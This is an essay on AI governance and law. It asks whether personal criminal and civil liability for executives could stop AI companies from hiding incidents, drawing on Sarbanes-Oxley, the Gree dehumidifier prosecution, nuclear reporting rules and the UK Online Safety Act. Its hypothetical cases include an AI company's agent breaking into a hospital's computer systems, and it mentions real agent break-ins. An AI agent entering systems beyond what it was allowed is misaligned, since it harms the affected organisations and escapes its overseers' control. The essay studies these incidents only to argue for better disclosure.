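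*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) uses the accounts of thousands of US companies from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how much they used two methods of making profits look better. A company can manipulate its accounting, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills than is likely. It can also change the business itself, by cutting research or offering discounts to pull sales forward. Accounting manipulation increased until 2002 and then fell significantly, while the use of business changes had been declining but rose after the Act.

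Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives, and 80 per cent said they would cut spending on items such as research and advertising to meet an earnings target. This supports the idea that managers will damage the business to meet a target. Such cuts are legal, and an executive who makes them can truthfully certify the accounts. An AI company could similarly make its certificates accurate by testing less, which would be worse than the spending cuts because outsiders depend on those tests to learn of a danger.

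It is hard to tell how much the signatures themselves achieved. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors, stopped them from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited, strengthened audit committees, protected whistleblowers and lengthened sentences for fraud. Section 404 added yearly reports on internal controls, which outside auditors began checking at larger companies in 2004. Prosecutors were also pursuing executives at Enron and WorldCom, and the stock market boom that had rewarded inflated profits was over. Nearly every listed company went through all of this at about the same time, so researchers have no good comparison group that had the other reforms but no signatures.

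Even the SEC's June 2002 order is an imperfect test. President George W. Bush signed the Act on 30 July, so by the August deadline investors knew that every listed company would soon have to certify.

### Which AI companies sign them

Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have filed certified reports for years. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, went public in June 2026.

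Sections 302 and 906 cover periodic reports, not registration statements, so they did not apply to the one Anthropic filed on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). The company began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Its offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic's first certified report should be its annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027, because an amended filing already included accounts to 30 September.

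Whoever is Anthropic's chief executive and chief financial officer at the time will sign the certifications. The current officeholders are Dario Amodei, named as chief executive in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Krishna Rao, who gave his position as chief financial officer in a *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026). Until then, the Securities Act of 1933 is a partial substitute. It lets investors sue the people who signed the registration statement over material falsehoods in it, and a wilful falsehood carries up to five years in prison.

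OpenAI, the company behind the year's two best-known break-ins, is still private, so none of its executives sign Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. In June it announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the SEC but had not decided when to list (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A confidential draft does not trigger the certifications. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected it to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

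### Why a grave incident may not be material

The certifications cover only what is *material*. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider important. For an event that might happen, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would affect the company.

Harm to other people counts only if it would matter to investors. Suppose that Calder is listed and as large as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If the hospital spent $50 million cleaning up after the intrusion by Calder's agent and Calder paid all of it, the bill would be 0.3 per cent of one quarter's revenue. A court could still find the incident material if it threatened Calder's reputation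 or exposed a flaw in its main product, but Calder's lawyers could reasonably advise that it was immaterial.

A theft of Calder's best model would be much easier to call material, because a competitor might get the company's most valuable asset for nothing. A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers threats to a company's own systems and information, so it would apply to the theft of the model's weights but not to the intrusion into the hospital.

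The virus test falls in between. Investors would care about the result if it delayed a launch or led to lawsuits. But if the head of research can launch on schedule and keep the result secret, the expected cost to shareholders may look small, even though the secrecy makes the risk to the public worse.

Listed companies publish many warnings. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the risk section of Anthropic's filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the amended filing, it added that it might "imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to Rijo. That addition is specific enough to be useful to people who do not own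 shares.

Critics found the rest less useful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the filing played down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) called for a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Both were partly objecting to the filing's purpose, which is to inform investors. The bigger problem where concealment is concerned is that a company can warn at length about incidents that might happen without mentioning any that already have.

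Courts sometimes treat a risk warning as a half-truth if it omits that the problem has already occurred. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. It fixed the flaw without telling the public, while its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, and no executive was criminally charged.

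The shareholders had a case because Alphabet had made a statement they could challenge as misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements. Investors have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

An executive who stays silent about an incident can commit a crime by trading the company's shares. In 2017, Jun Ying, an executive at the credit bureau Equifax, worked out that hackers had breached the company. He sold nearly $1 million of its shares before the public knew, and a judge sentenced him to four months in prison for insider trading. Calder's head of security would take the same risk only if she sold shares while hiding the theft.

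### What company filings reveal about known incidents

The best evidence on how investors learn of AI incidents comes from Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues in *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026). They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. The researchers used AI models to sort incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. They then examined whether the company had warned investors about the type of risk involved in the incident.

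In half of the cases (950), the company did not warn of that type of risk either before the incident or in its next report. Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the harm. Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation.

The share of incidents that companies' warnings did not cover fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But this measure is generous, because a general warning about AI errors counts as covering an error that injures someone. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent, and only 23 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the incident specifically.

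Allmendinger and colleagues do not treat the missing warnings as violations of the law, because a company need not disclose a risk that is immaterial to investors. They also cannot tell whether an incident cost a company nothing or the company hid the cost.

The databases rely on media coverage, so the sample would not include an incident that a company hid successfully. This limits what the study can show about concealment. The sample also excludes incidents that involve only private companies, although Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic was also private during the period they studied.

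Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could make harms material by fining companies for them. The same reasoning applies to fines for hiding incidents. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be immaterial to a company of Anthropic's size. The European Union's maximum of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue. A realistic prospect of a fine that large could bring the underlying incident within what the chief executive has to certify.

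### The SolarWinds case

The case of SolarWinds, a Texas software company, shows the extent and limits of securities law when a security failure is plainly serious. Russian government hackers planted malicious code in the company's software, and up to 18,000 customers, including US government agencies, had installed the compromised software by the time the attack became public in December 2020. The company's shares lost about a quarter of their value in two days.

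In October 2023 the SEC brought a civil case against SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. The SEC said that the two officers who certified the company's reports relied on internal certificates signed by Brown, who was not a certifying officer himself.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims in the SolarWinds case. He found that the company's general risk warnings were adequate and that its first report of the attack was not misleading. He also held that the law on internal accounting controls does not cover cybersecurity. The SEC had argued that SolarWinds's disclosure controls were defective because staff had underrated two earlier incidents and not reported them to senior managers. Engelmayer held that mistakes in applying a system do not by themselves prove that the system was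 defective.

Under that last ruling, an investor case based on the failure of OpenAI's teams to pool what they knew would probably have been weak, even if the company had been publicly listed in the summer of 2026.

In the claim that survived, the SEC alleged that a security statement on SolarWinds's website described strong passwords and access controls that Brown knew the company lacked. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, so no court decided whether Brown had deceived anyone. The agency said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The 2024 ruling still suggests that Calder's head of research, who signed a specific false statement, would be more exposed under investor law than a chief executive who left a general warning unchanged.

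### California's perjury clause

California considered a similar certification for AI safety. Early versions of Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to certify each year that they were complying with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign under penalty of perjury, which in California carries up to four years in prison.

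Start-up founders and investors objected that developers could go to jail for misjudging what a model might do. Wiener replied, correctly, that perjury requires a deliberate lie. But the critics had a point about what the certificate covered, because complying with the early bill included giving reasonable assurance that a model would not cause catastrophic harm. Such an assurance is partly a prediction, and if a disaster followed, prosecutors would be tempted to search the signatory's messages for private doubts.

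Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024, along with other provisions that the industry opposed. He said opponents had misrepresented it and that civil penalties would deter lying well enough. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill that reached the governor, still required a statement of compliance and incident reports to the attorney general. It would have required developers to report a theft of model weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California's later law, SB 53, has neither the perjury clause nor such a broad duty to report stolen weights.

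### An AI incident certificate

A certificate about past events would avoid the main problem with SB 1047's. An executive may not know whether a model is safe, but can find out whether the company has recorded a break-in. A quarterly certificate, sent in confidence to a federal agency, might read:

> A "listed event" means that (a) someone copied the weights of one of our frontier models without permission; (b) one of our models entered another organisation's computer systems without permission; or (c) a test result crossed a danger threshold in our published safety framework. As chief executive, I certify that (1) I have read the attached report and the company's incident log for this quarter; (2) I have asked the heads of security, research and model testing in writing whether they know of any listed event or any false statement in our safety reports, and I attach their signed answers;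 (3) to my knowledge, the attached report truthfully describes every listed event that the company discovered this quarter; and (4) to my knowledge, the safety reports we published this quarter accurately state the results of our tests.

Since 2010, Congress has required listed mine operators to include safety violations and deaths in their financial reports, even when these are not "material", meaning important to investors. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared those operators' mines with mines that had no listed owner and found that injuries fell by about 13 per cent. The safety records were already public on a government website, so the drop seems to have come from drawing investors' and senior managers' attention to them.

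The certificate works best in the hospital case. Calder's chief executive has read the internal write-up, so he must either report the intrusion or sign something he knows is false. The false signature, unlike his silence, would violate the ban on false statements to the federal government. Prosecutors would need the write-up, proof that he had read it, and his signature, but they would not have to show that an AI agent can commit a felony.

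The head of security has disguised the theft of the weights, so the chief executive signs a false certificate believing it is true and commits no crime. The certificate is useful because of the head of security's own written answer. If she denies knowing of a theft in a document that she knows will go to a federal agency, prosecutors no longer have to prove why she deleted the records. Someone willing to delete records may also be willing to sign a lie. But she had also told her team to log the theft as a failed intrusion, and if team leaders had to sign too, one of them might refuse, as Weston Smith did at first.

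In the virus test case, the head of research would have to repeat her lie to the government in a signed certificate or contradict the report she had published. Repeating the lie would bring it under the federal false-statements law, which does not cover her lie to the public. Whether the test result counts as a listed event depends on the threshold in Calder's framework, which Calder wrote and could make vague. The certificate also might not be due until months after the launch, so preventing the launch would require a separate signature beforehand.

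Certification would have had similar limits in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach was late, but it still went out before a certificate for that quarter would have been due. Until Anthropic reviewed its old tests in July, its chief executive could have signed an inaccurate certificate in good faith. Certification can make it dangerous for executives to hide a known incident past the end of a quarter, but protecting victims before then requires a separate reporting deadline.

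## Laws that punish individuals for failing to report a danger

A quarterly certificate comes too late for the victim of a fast-moving incident, so a law meant to protect victims also needs a short reporting deadline. US federal law already sets such deadlines for sellers of consumer products and for nuclear firms. Executives who ignore them can personally face prison in the consumer products industry and fines in the nuclear industry. In both industries, the government must show that the executive knew of the danger, which protects executives whose staff didn't tell them about it.

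### The Gree dehumidifiers

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report dangerous products "immediately" to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). A company must report once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The CPSC takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours, according to Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025). A company that is unsure whether it must report normally gets 10 working days to investigate first.

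The Act also punishes any director, officer or agent who "knowingly and willfully authorizes, orders, or performs" a violation. Approving the company's silence is itself an offence, even if the executive has no duty of his own. Sullivan's case left open whether an executive needs such a duty.

Congress made this offence a felony in 2008, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, but prosecutors did not charge any executive with it until 2019. That year they indicted Charley Loh, chief executive of Gree USA, and Simon Chu, its chief administrative officer. Both were part-owners of the company, which imported dehumidifiers made by Gree's Chinese manufacturing company.

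The fullest account of what they did is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). It gives only the prosecution's side, but it draws on recorded meetings, internal emails and Loh's sworn testimony. In July 2012 the two men saw a YouTube video of one of their dehumidifiers burning and immediately thought of a recall. Over the next two months they circulated the CPSC's recall handbook to company officers and discussed the criminal liability they could face for withholding information.

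On 19 September they met representatives of the manufacturer, confirmed the defects and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months. Reports of fires kept arriving. An outside laboratory confirmed the hazard, and their own lawyer warned them that they had to report it, but they kept selling the machines instead of reporting it. When they did report in March and April 2013, they left out the defects they knew about and described the machines as "safe for use as intended".

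Loh and Chu's companies sold 285,596 of the defective machines in the first four months of 2013. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* links the recalled Gree machines to more than 450 reported fires, and the CPSC has warned that the machines may also be connected to four deaths.

In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the CPSC, but acquitted them of wire fraud. The acquittal shows how much the reporting duty can matter, because wire fraud was a charge prosecutors could have brought even without that duty.

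The conspiracy charge covers an agreement to obstruct a federal agency's lawful work by deceit. Unlike obstruction under § 1505, it does not require a pending proceeding, so two AI executives who agreed to deceive an agency could commit it before any investigation began. But the agency must have a relevant function for them to obstruct. The CPSC has a statutory system for receiving reports of dangerous products, but Congress has not yet created one for AI incidents.

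### What the sentences achieved

In June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and a $12,000 fine, and Chu to 38 months and a $5,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for ten years each, and the defence for probation. Both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025), but the court does not seem to have published a decision. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) ordered Loh to report to prison by 15 September 2025.

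At the hearing, a prosecutor argued that a maximum sentence was needed to frighten other executives into reporting, because the CPSC is too small to police every business. Fischer reasoned that executives would probably hear about the case from their lawyers anyway, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). Several law firms did send alerts to clients, as she predicted, but that does not show that any company reported a defect sooner because of the case.

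The delay before punishment weakens the deterrent. Fischer sentenced the men almost 13 years after they saw the video. In the meantime, they received more than $6 million in bonuses for their work on dehumidifiers. An AI executive deciding this week whether to report a break-in may not care much about a prison term that could begin in the late 2030s, particularly if prosecutors rarely bring such cases.

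Loh's lawyer objected that the Chinese manufacturer had pressed his client to delay, yet its executives avoided prosecution under a $91 million corporate settlement. The prosecutor answered that it is practically impossible to prosecute people who live in China. That explains the difference in treatment, but the difference is still unfair if the lawyer's account is right. The difficulty also limits these laws in practice, because a company could leave the decision to stay silent to someone outside the country.

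A large fine on a company that has stopped trading is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour, whereas its executives can still go to prison. Royal Sovereign, an importer of portable air conditioners, allegedly knew in July 2010 of about 16 fires, but told the CPSC that November that it knew of two. It was defunct by the time it pleaded guilty, in August 2025, to failing to report. The government suspended all but $100,000 of a $16 million civil penalty because the company could not pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *When Silence Speaks* (2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Company Sentenced for Failing to Report Dangerously Defective Air Conditioners* announced a further $8 million criminal fine in 2026. A bankrupt AI start-up could pose the same problem.

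If Congress passed an AI version of the law used against Loh and Chu, it would apply to Calder's chief executive in the hospital case, because his decision to tell no one amounts to authorising the company's silence. Prosecutors would not need to prove a payment, a doctored agreement or a felony by somebody else. They would still have to prove that he knew he was breaking the law. This was unusually easy to prove against Loh and Chu because they had discussed their own liability. It would be much harder if the law defined a reportable incident vaguely.

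### Section 206 and the nuclear industry

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 places a duty to report on individual directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, run or supply parts for regulated nuclear facilities. Under the U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022), they must immediately notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if they obtain information reasonably indicating a breach of the NRC's rules on substantial safety hazards or a defect that could create such a hazard.

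An officer is excused only if he has "actual knowledge" that the NRC already has adequate information. He cannot assume that a colleague has passed the information on, and telling his chief executive does not satisfy the duty. Under a rule like section 206, every director or responsible officer at Uber who knew of the 2016 breach would have had to make sure somebody told the regulator.

An officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty. The current maximum in the Code of Federal Regulations is $372,240 per violation, and each day counts separately. An officer who stayed silent for a month could be fined more than $11 million, far more than Loh and Chu were fined, though this penalty carries no risk of prison. According to the NRC's *Failure to notify*, the personal penalty applies only to people not covered by the NRC's separate rules on deliberate misconduct.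 Under the same regulation, the NRC can fine a licensed company for failing to notify without proving that anyone knew.

The internal procedure that the NRC requires under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* may be the more useful model for AI companies. A firm has up to 60 days after discovering a possible problem to work out whether the problem could create a substantial safety hazard. If the evaluation will take longer, the firm must send the NRC an interim report. The firm must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days of finding a reportable defect. The NRC must receive a first notice within two days and a written one within 30 days, both counted from when the officer was informed.

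This procedure sets a fixed route for reporting bad news to someone with the authority to act. Separate teams at OpenAI each knew part of what the agents were doing, and a required evaluation might have combined their knowledge.

But the nuclear timetable would be far too slow for a break-in. A firm could wait more than two months before giving its first notice, so OpenAI's 29-day delay in the Medicare case could have been within the limit. The rules also define "discovery" as the completion of the document that first identifies the problem, so a manager who wanted more time would have a reason to leave that document unfinished.

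### The executive whom nobody told

Suppose a new law requires Calder to report the result of its virus test to a federal agency. The head of research keeps the result from the chief executive, and the company launches the model without reporting it. Whether the chief executive has committed a crime depends on the mental state the law requires.

*Actual knowledge* means being aware that something is true. Prosecutors can prove it indirectly, for example by showing that the chief executive attended a meeting where the testers presented their results. Receiving an email without reading it does not give him actual knowledge of its contents, although a jury may not believe that he left it unread.

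*Wilful blindness* is the usual answer to an executive who took care not to find out. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a deep fryer. A subsidiary of Global-Tech had copied a fryer made by SEB, a French company. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell the lawyer about the copying. The Court held that a person is wilfully blind if he:

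1. believes there is a high probability that a fact exists; and
2. takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Court drew on criminal law, and appeal courts have since applied its test in criminal cases. Neither recklessness nor negligence meets the test, so a chief executive who is merely too busy to ask about test results is not wilfully blind.

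The *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, which developed in food and drug cases, does not require knowledge. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the shipments. The Court accepted that the law could place the burden on an otherwise innocent person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

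*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park about them, and found more on a later visit. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. Officers can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

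Inspectors had told Park about the problem, and his defence was that he had delegated it. Even so, *Park* is often cited against executives who say that nobody told them.

Applied to Calder, the three standards give different results depending on why the chief executive did not know.

| Why he did not know about the virus test | Actual knowledge | Wilful blindness | Responsible corporate officer |
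|---|---|---|---|
| He asked the head of research, who showed him faked results | No | No | Possibly guilty, unless he can show that he was powerless |
| He never asked, and Calder had no procedure for sending him such results | No | No | Guilty |
| He heard that the testers were alarmed, cancelled their briefing and told them not to write to him | Hard to prove | Yes | Guilty |

The last column is hypothetical, because courts apply the doctrine only under certain public welfare statutes and none of them covers AI models.

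### Should ignorance be a defence?

The case for holding executives liable for dangers they did not know about is that they are better able than customers to prevent the harm. Customers cannot inspect a warehouse for rats or test a model for dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive can decide how many people do that work and whether they can reach him with bad news. If the law punishes only those who know of a danger, an executive can lower his legal risk by hearing less. Requiring knowledge also favours executives of large companies, where information has to pass through more people to reach the top.

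A modest penalty might be enough to change this. The chief executive in the table's second row could have protected himself by setting up a procedure and asking a few questions, which is what the public would want from him. Prosecutors would also avoid a long dispute about his state of mind.

The objection is that criminal punishment normally requires blame, and the chief executive in the first row has done little to deserve any. He asked the right person and received a convincing lie. Convicting him might make other executives more careful, but it would use him to frighten them. A possible defence does not fully answer the objection, because he would have to rely on a prosecutor's restraint or a jury's view of what was in his power.

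The objection becomes much stronger if prison is possible. Jack and Peter DeCoster ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. They pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and the government accepted that it had no evidence they knew the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences 2–1 in 2016. The majority relied partly on evidence that the DeCosters had been negligent, so the case does not clearly establish that a blameless officer can go to prison.

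Park and the DeCosters were punished for contaminated food, not for failing to tell a regulator about it. Their cases are also an imperfect model for a reporting law, because an officer can clean a warehouse more thoroughly without knowing whether it contains rats, but he cannot report a test result he has never heard of. Threatening to punish him for failing to report can make him look harder for bad news, but it cannot make him disclose what he does not find. It would be more honest to require him to maintain a proper system for finding problems, and to punish him for neglecting it.

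### Britain's named managers

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates online services such as social networks and search engines, takes roughly this approach. The regulator, Ofcom, can send a company an information notice, a legally binding demand for information. The notice can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance, and to inform that manager.

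If the company then commits an offence by failing to comply, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. Similar rules apply if the company knowingly or recklessly gives Ofcom false information, or destroys information to keep it from Ofcom. The maximum sentence for these information offences is two years in prison.

The manager has some protection. The company has a defence if it could not reasonably have complied in time and has since taken all reasonable steps to comply. The manager also has his own defences if he had held the post too briefly to do anything or did not know the company had named him.

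This standard deals sensibly with an executive who was not told about a danger. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he knew of the missing information, but he can point to what he did to obtain it. If Calder's chief executive were the named manager and had asked for the test results in writing and checked what he received, he should be safe from conviction even if the results were faked. If he had never asked, he probably would not be. A company might try to name a junior employee as a scapegoat, but this is harder because the named person must be a senior manager who can secure compliance.

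The main weakness is that the duty begins only when Ofcom asks for information. An executive who learns of an incident that no regulator has asked about can stay silent without committing an information offence. A law on this model would therefore not punish silence in the hospital case unless an agency sent regular notices asking every frontier developer about break-ins by its AI agents.

The information offences have applied since January 2024, but nobody seems to have prosecuted a named manager yet. Ofcom has fined companies instead. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court, arguing that British law does not bind it. A British offence may also have little effect on an AI executive in California who has no reason to travel to Britain.

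### The Hide No Harm bills

Congress has considered a general offence of hiding deadly dangers. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Some employees had known about problems with the switch for about a decade. The company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Mary Barra, who had become chief executive that January, told Congress she had learned of the defect only after taking the job. An investigation by the company's outside lawyers found that information about the defect had not reached senior executives.

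Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Hide No Harm Act in July 2014 and again in 2015. Under the bill, a responsible corporate officer who knew of a serious danger from a product or business practice would have committed a crime by failing to report it to a federal agency within 24 hours. The officer would also have had to make sure employees and others at risk were warned. The maximum sentence would have been five years.

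The bills used the phrase "responsible corporate officer" but applied only to officers who knew of the danger. They might therefore have missed the people at the centre of the General Motors case. Barra said that she did not know of the defect, and many of those who did were engineers and lawyers who may have been too junior to count as responsible officers. In 2015 General Motors agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges that included concealing the defect from its regulator, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

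Neither bill reached a committee vote, so there is no official explanation of why they failed. Party politics was probably the main reason. The sponsors were Democrats, while Republicans controlled the House throughout and the Senate from January 2015. Many members of Congress also worried that federal law already contained too many crimes. In November 2015 the House Judiciary Committee approved a bill to narrow criminal liability by requiring prosecutors to prove a guilty mind for more federal offences.

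The bills also covered every serious danger in every industry, which left executives to decide within 24 hours whether a disputed finding qualified. This weakness would matter more for AI, because engineers can test an ignition switch until it fails, but people can honestly disagree about a result like the virus test's. The nuclear rules allow time for an evaluation, and the CPSC allows 10 working days for an investigation. A similar period would suit the virus test, but it would be harder to justify for the theft of model weights or a break-in at a hospital, where the company can report the basic facts before it fully understands what happened.

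### How the laws compare

The product safety law and section 206 come closest to a duty to report a danger without being asked. The food and drug law has no reporting deadline because it punishes the underlying violation. The table gives the maximum penalties for individuals.

| Law | Who can be liable | Trigger | Mental state | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer Product Safety Act** | Directors, officers and agents | Information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product is dangerous | Knowing and wilful | "Immediately", read as 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | Five years in prison and a fine |
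| **Section 206 (nuclear)** | Directors and responsible officers | Information reasonably indicating a serious defect or breach | Knowing and conscious | Two days after the officer receives the information | Civil penalty of $372,240 per violation per day |
| **Food and drug law (*Park*)** | Officers with authority to prevent or correct the violation | A violation, such as shipping contaminated food | None for the basic offence | None | One year in prison and a fine for a first offence |
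| **Online Safety Act (UK)** | The senior manager named to Ofcom | The company's failure to answer an information notice properly | Failure to take all reasonable steps | The date in the notice | Two years in prison for the most serious information offences |
| **Hide No Harm bills (never passed)** | Responsible corporate officers | A serious danger from a product or business practice | Knowledge | 24 hours | Five years in prison and a fine |

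## The executive's choice between disclosing and hiding

Product safety and nuclear law rely on the idea that an executive will report a danger rather than risk personal punishment. For the same threat to make AI companies disclose more, four things have to be true:

1. An identifiable person decides whether the company discloses.
2. That person thinks a hidden incident is likely enough to come out.
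3. The penalty for hiding outweighs what that person would lose by disclosing.
4. The company cannot absorb the penalty.

These conditions may hold for a break-in by an AI agent, because the victim might notice it, but they may not hold for a dangerous test result that nobody outside the company has seen. Even when they all hold, the threat of criminal liability cannot push an executive to disclose an incident they never learn about.

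### Who decides

The threat of prison can influence only someone who realises there is a decision to make. In the hospital case, Calder's chief executive has read the write-up and knows the choice is his. In real companies, it is often less clear who is responsible for the decision. In the Medicare case, for example, it is still unclear who chose to wait. If each manager assumed another was handling the notice, none of them would have weighed disclosure against the risk of prison.

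Legislators can assign responsibility in advance, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does by requiring executives to certify financial reports and as Britain does by requiring companies to name a responsible manager. This helps when responsibility is divided, but it doesn't stop executives from relying on legal advice. If the definition of a reportable incident is vague, a lawyer can honestly advise in a memo that no report is due, and that memo would remove most of the threat of prosecution.

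### What hiding has to cost

Suppose that Calder's chief executive would lose an amount L by disclosing the hospital break-in, through a delayed launch, a smaller bonus or the end of his job. If he hides it, there is a chance q that it comes out anyway. He then suffers the same loss plus an extra penalty for hiding, whose expected size is F. On average, hiding costs him q(L + F). Disclosing is cheaper when L < q(L + F), which is the same as:

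F > L(1 − q)/q

The units are arbitrary, so let L be 10. F is an average over all hidden incidents that are discovered, including those where prosecutors charge nobody. At Cruise and General Motors, prosecutors settled with the company and charged no individuals. If only a quarter of discovered cases end in punishment, the sentence has to be four times as heavy to keep F the same. The last column of the table assumes that the executive counts a year in prison as a loss of 40.

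| Chance that a hidden incident comes out (q) | F must exceed | Sentence must exceed, if a quarter of discovered cases end in punishment | The same sentence in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190 | 760 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 160 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 1 |

The product safety law used against the Gree executives has a five-year maximum. That would be enough to deter concealment if a fifth of hidden incidents came out, but far too short if only one in twenty did. Longer sentences would help less than the table implies, because a conviction alone can end an executive's career, and the first year in prison probably does more damage to their life than the tenth.

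Long delays like the one in the Gree case also raise the threshold for F. If Calder's chief executive discounts future losses by 10 per cent a year, he counts a penalty ten years away at about 39 per cent of its full size. At q = 0.2, the threshold then rises from 40 to about 104. He may also expect to have left Calder, with his bonuses paid, before anyone finds out. If the penalty for hiding would then be his only loss from discovery, F has to exceed 50 rather than 40.

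For most known AI incidents, no reporting law currently adds anything to F. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 AI agent incidents from 2026 and concluded that nearly all appear to fall outside California's reporting duty.

The calculation can also overstate how secretive executives are. With a low q and no clear penalty for silence, the formula implies that OpenAI should have kept quiet about the Medicare breach, but it eventually told Services Australia. Perhaps L was small, because one more breach added little to the bad news after Hugging Face, or even negative, because OpenAI needed to look candid. Some executives will also disclose because they think it is right. The threat of prosecution matters for the others, and nobody knows how many there are.

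### Once the executive has started hiding

Let q be 0.2 and F be 50. On the day Calder's chief executive reads the write-up, he would lose 10 by disclosing and 12 on average by hiding, so he should disclose. Suppose he panics and says nothing. A month later his silence is already a crime, and if he came forward he would lose the original 10 plus the penalty of 50. If he keeps hiding, he still loses 12 on average, because he loses the 60 only if somebody finds out.

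Unless the law punishes a late report less than a discovered concealment, an executive who has missed the reporting deadline always does better by staying quiet, as long as discovery is less than certain. A heavier penalty strengthens this incentive. The threat of punishment therefore has most of its effect in the first days after an incident, when the facts are least clear.

A new chief executive is in a better position to disclose, because he has hidden nothing and can blame his predecessor. At Uber, Dara Khosrowshahi disclosed the 2016 breach after he took over and learned of it. Someone planning to hide an incident has to account for the chance that a successor will disclose it, which raises q over time.

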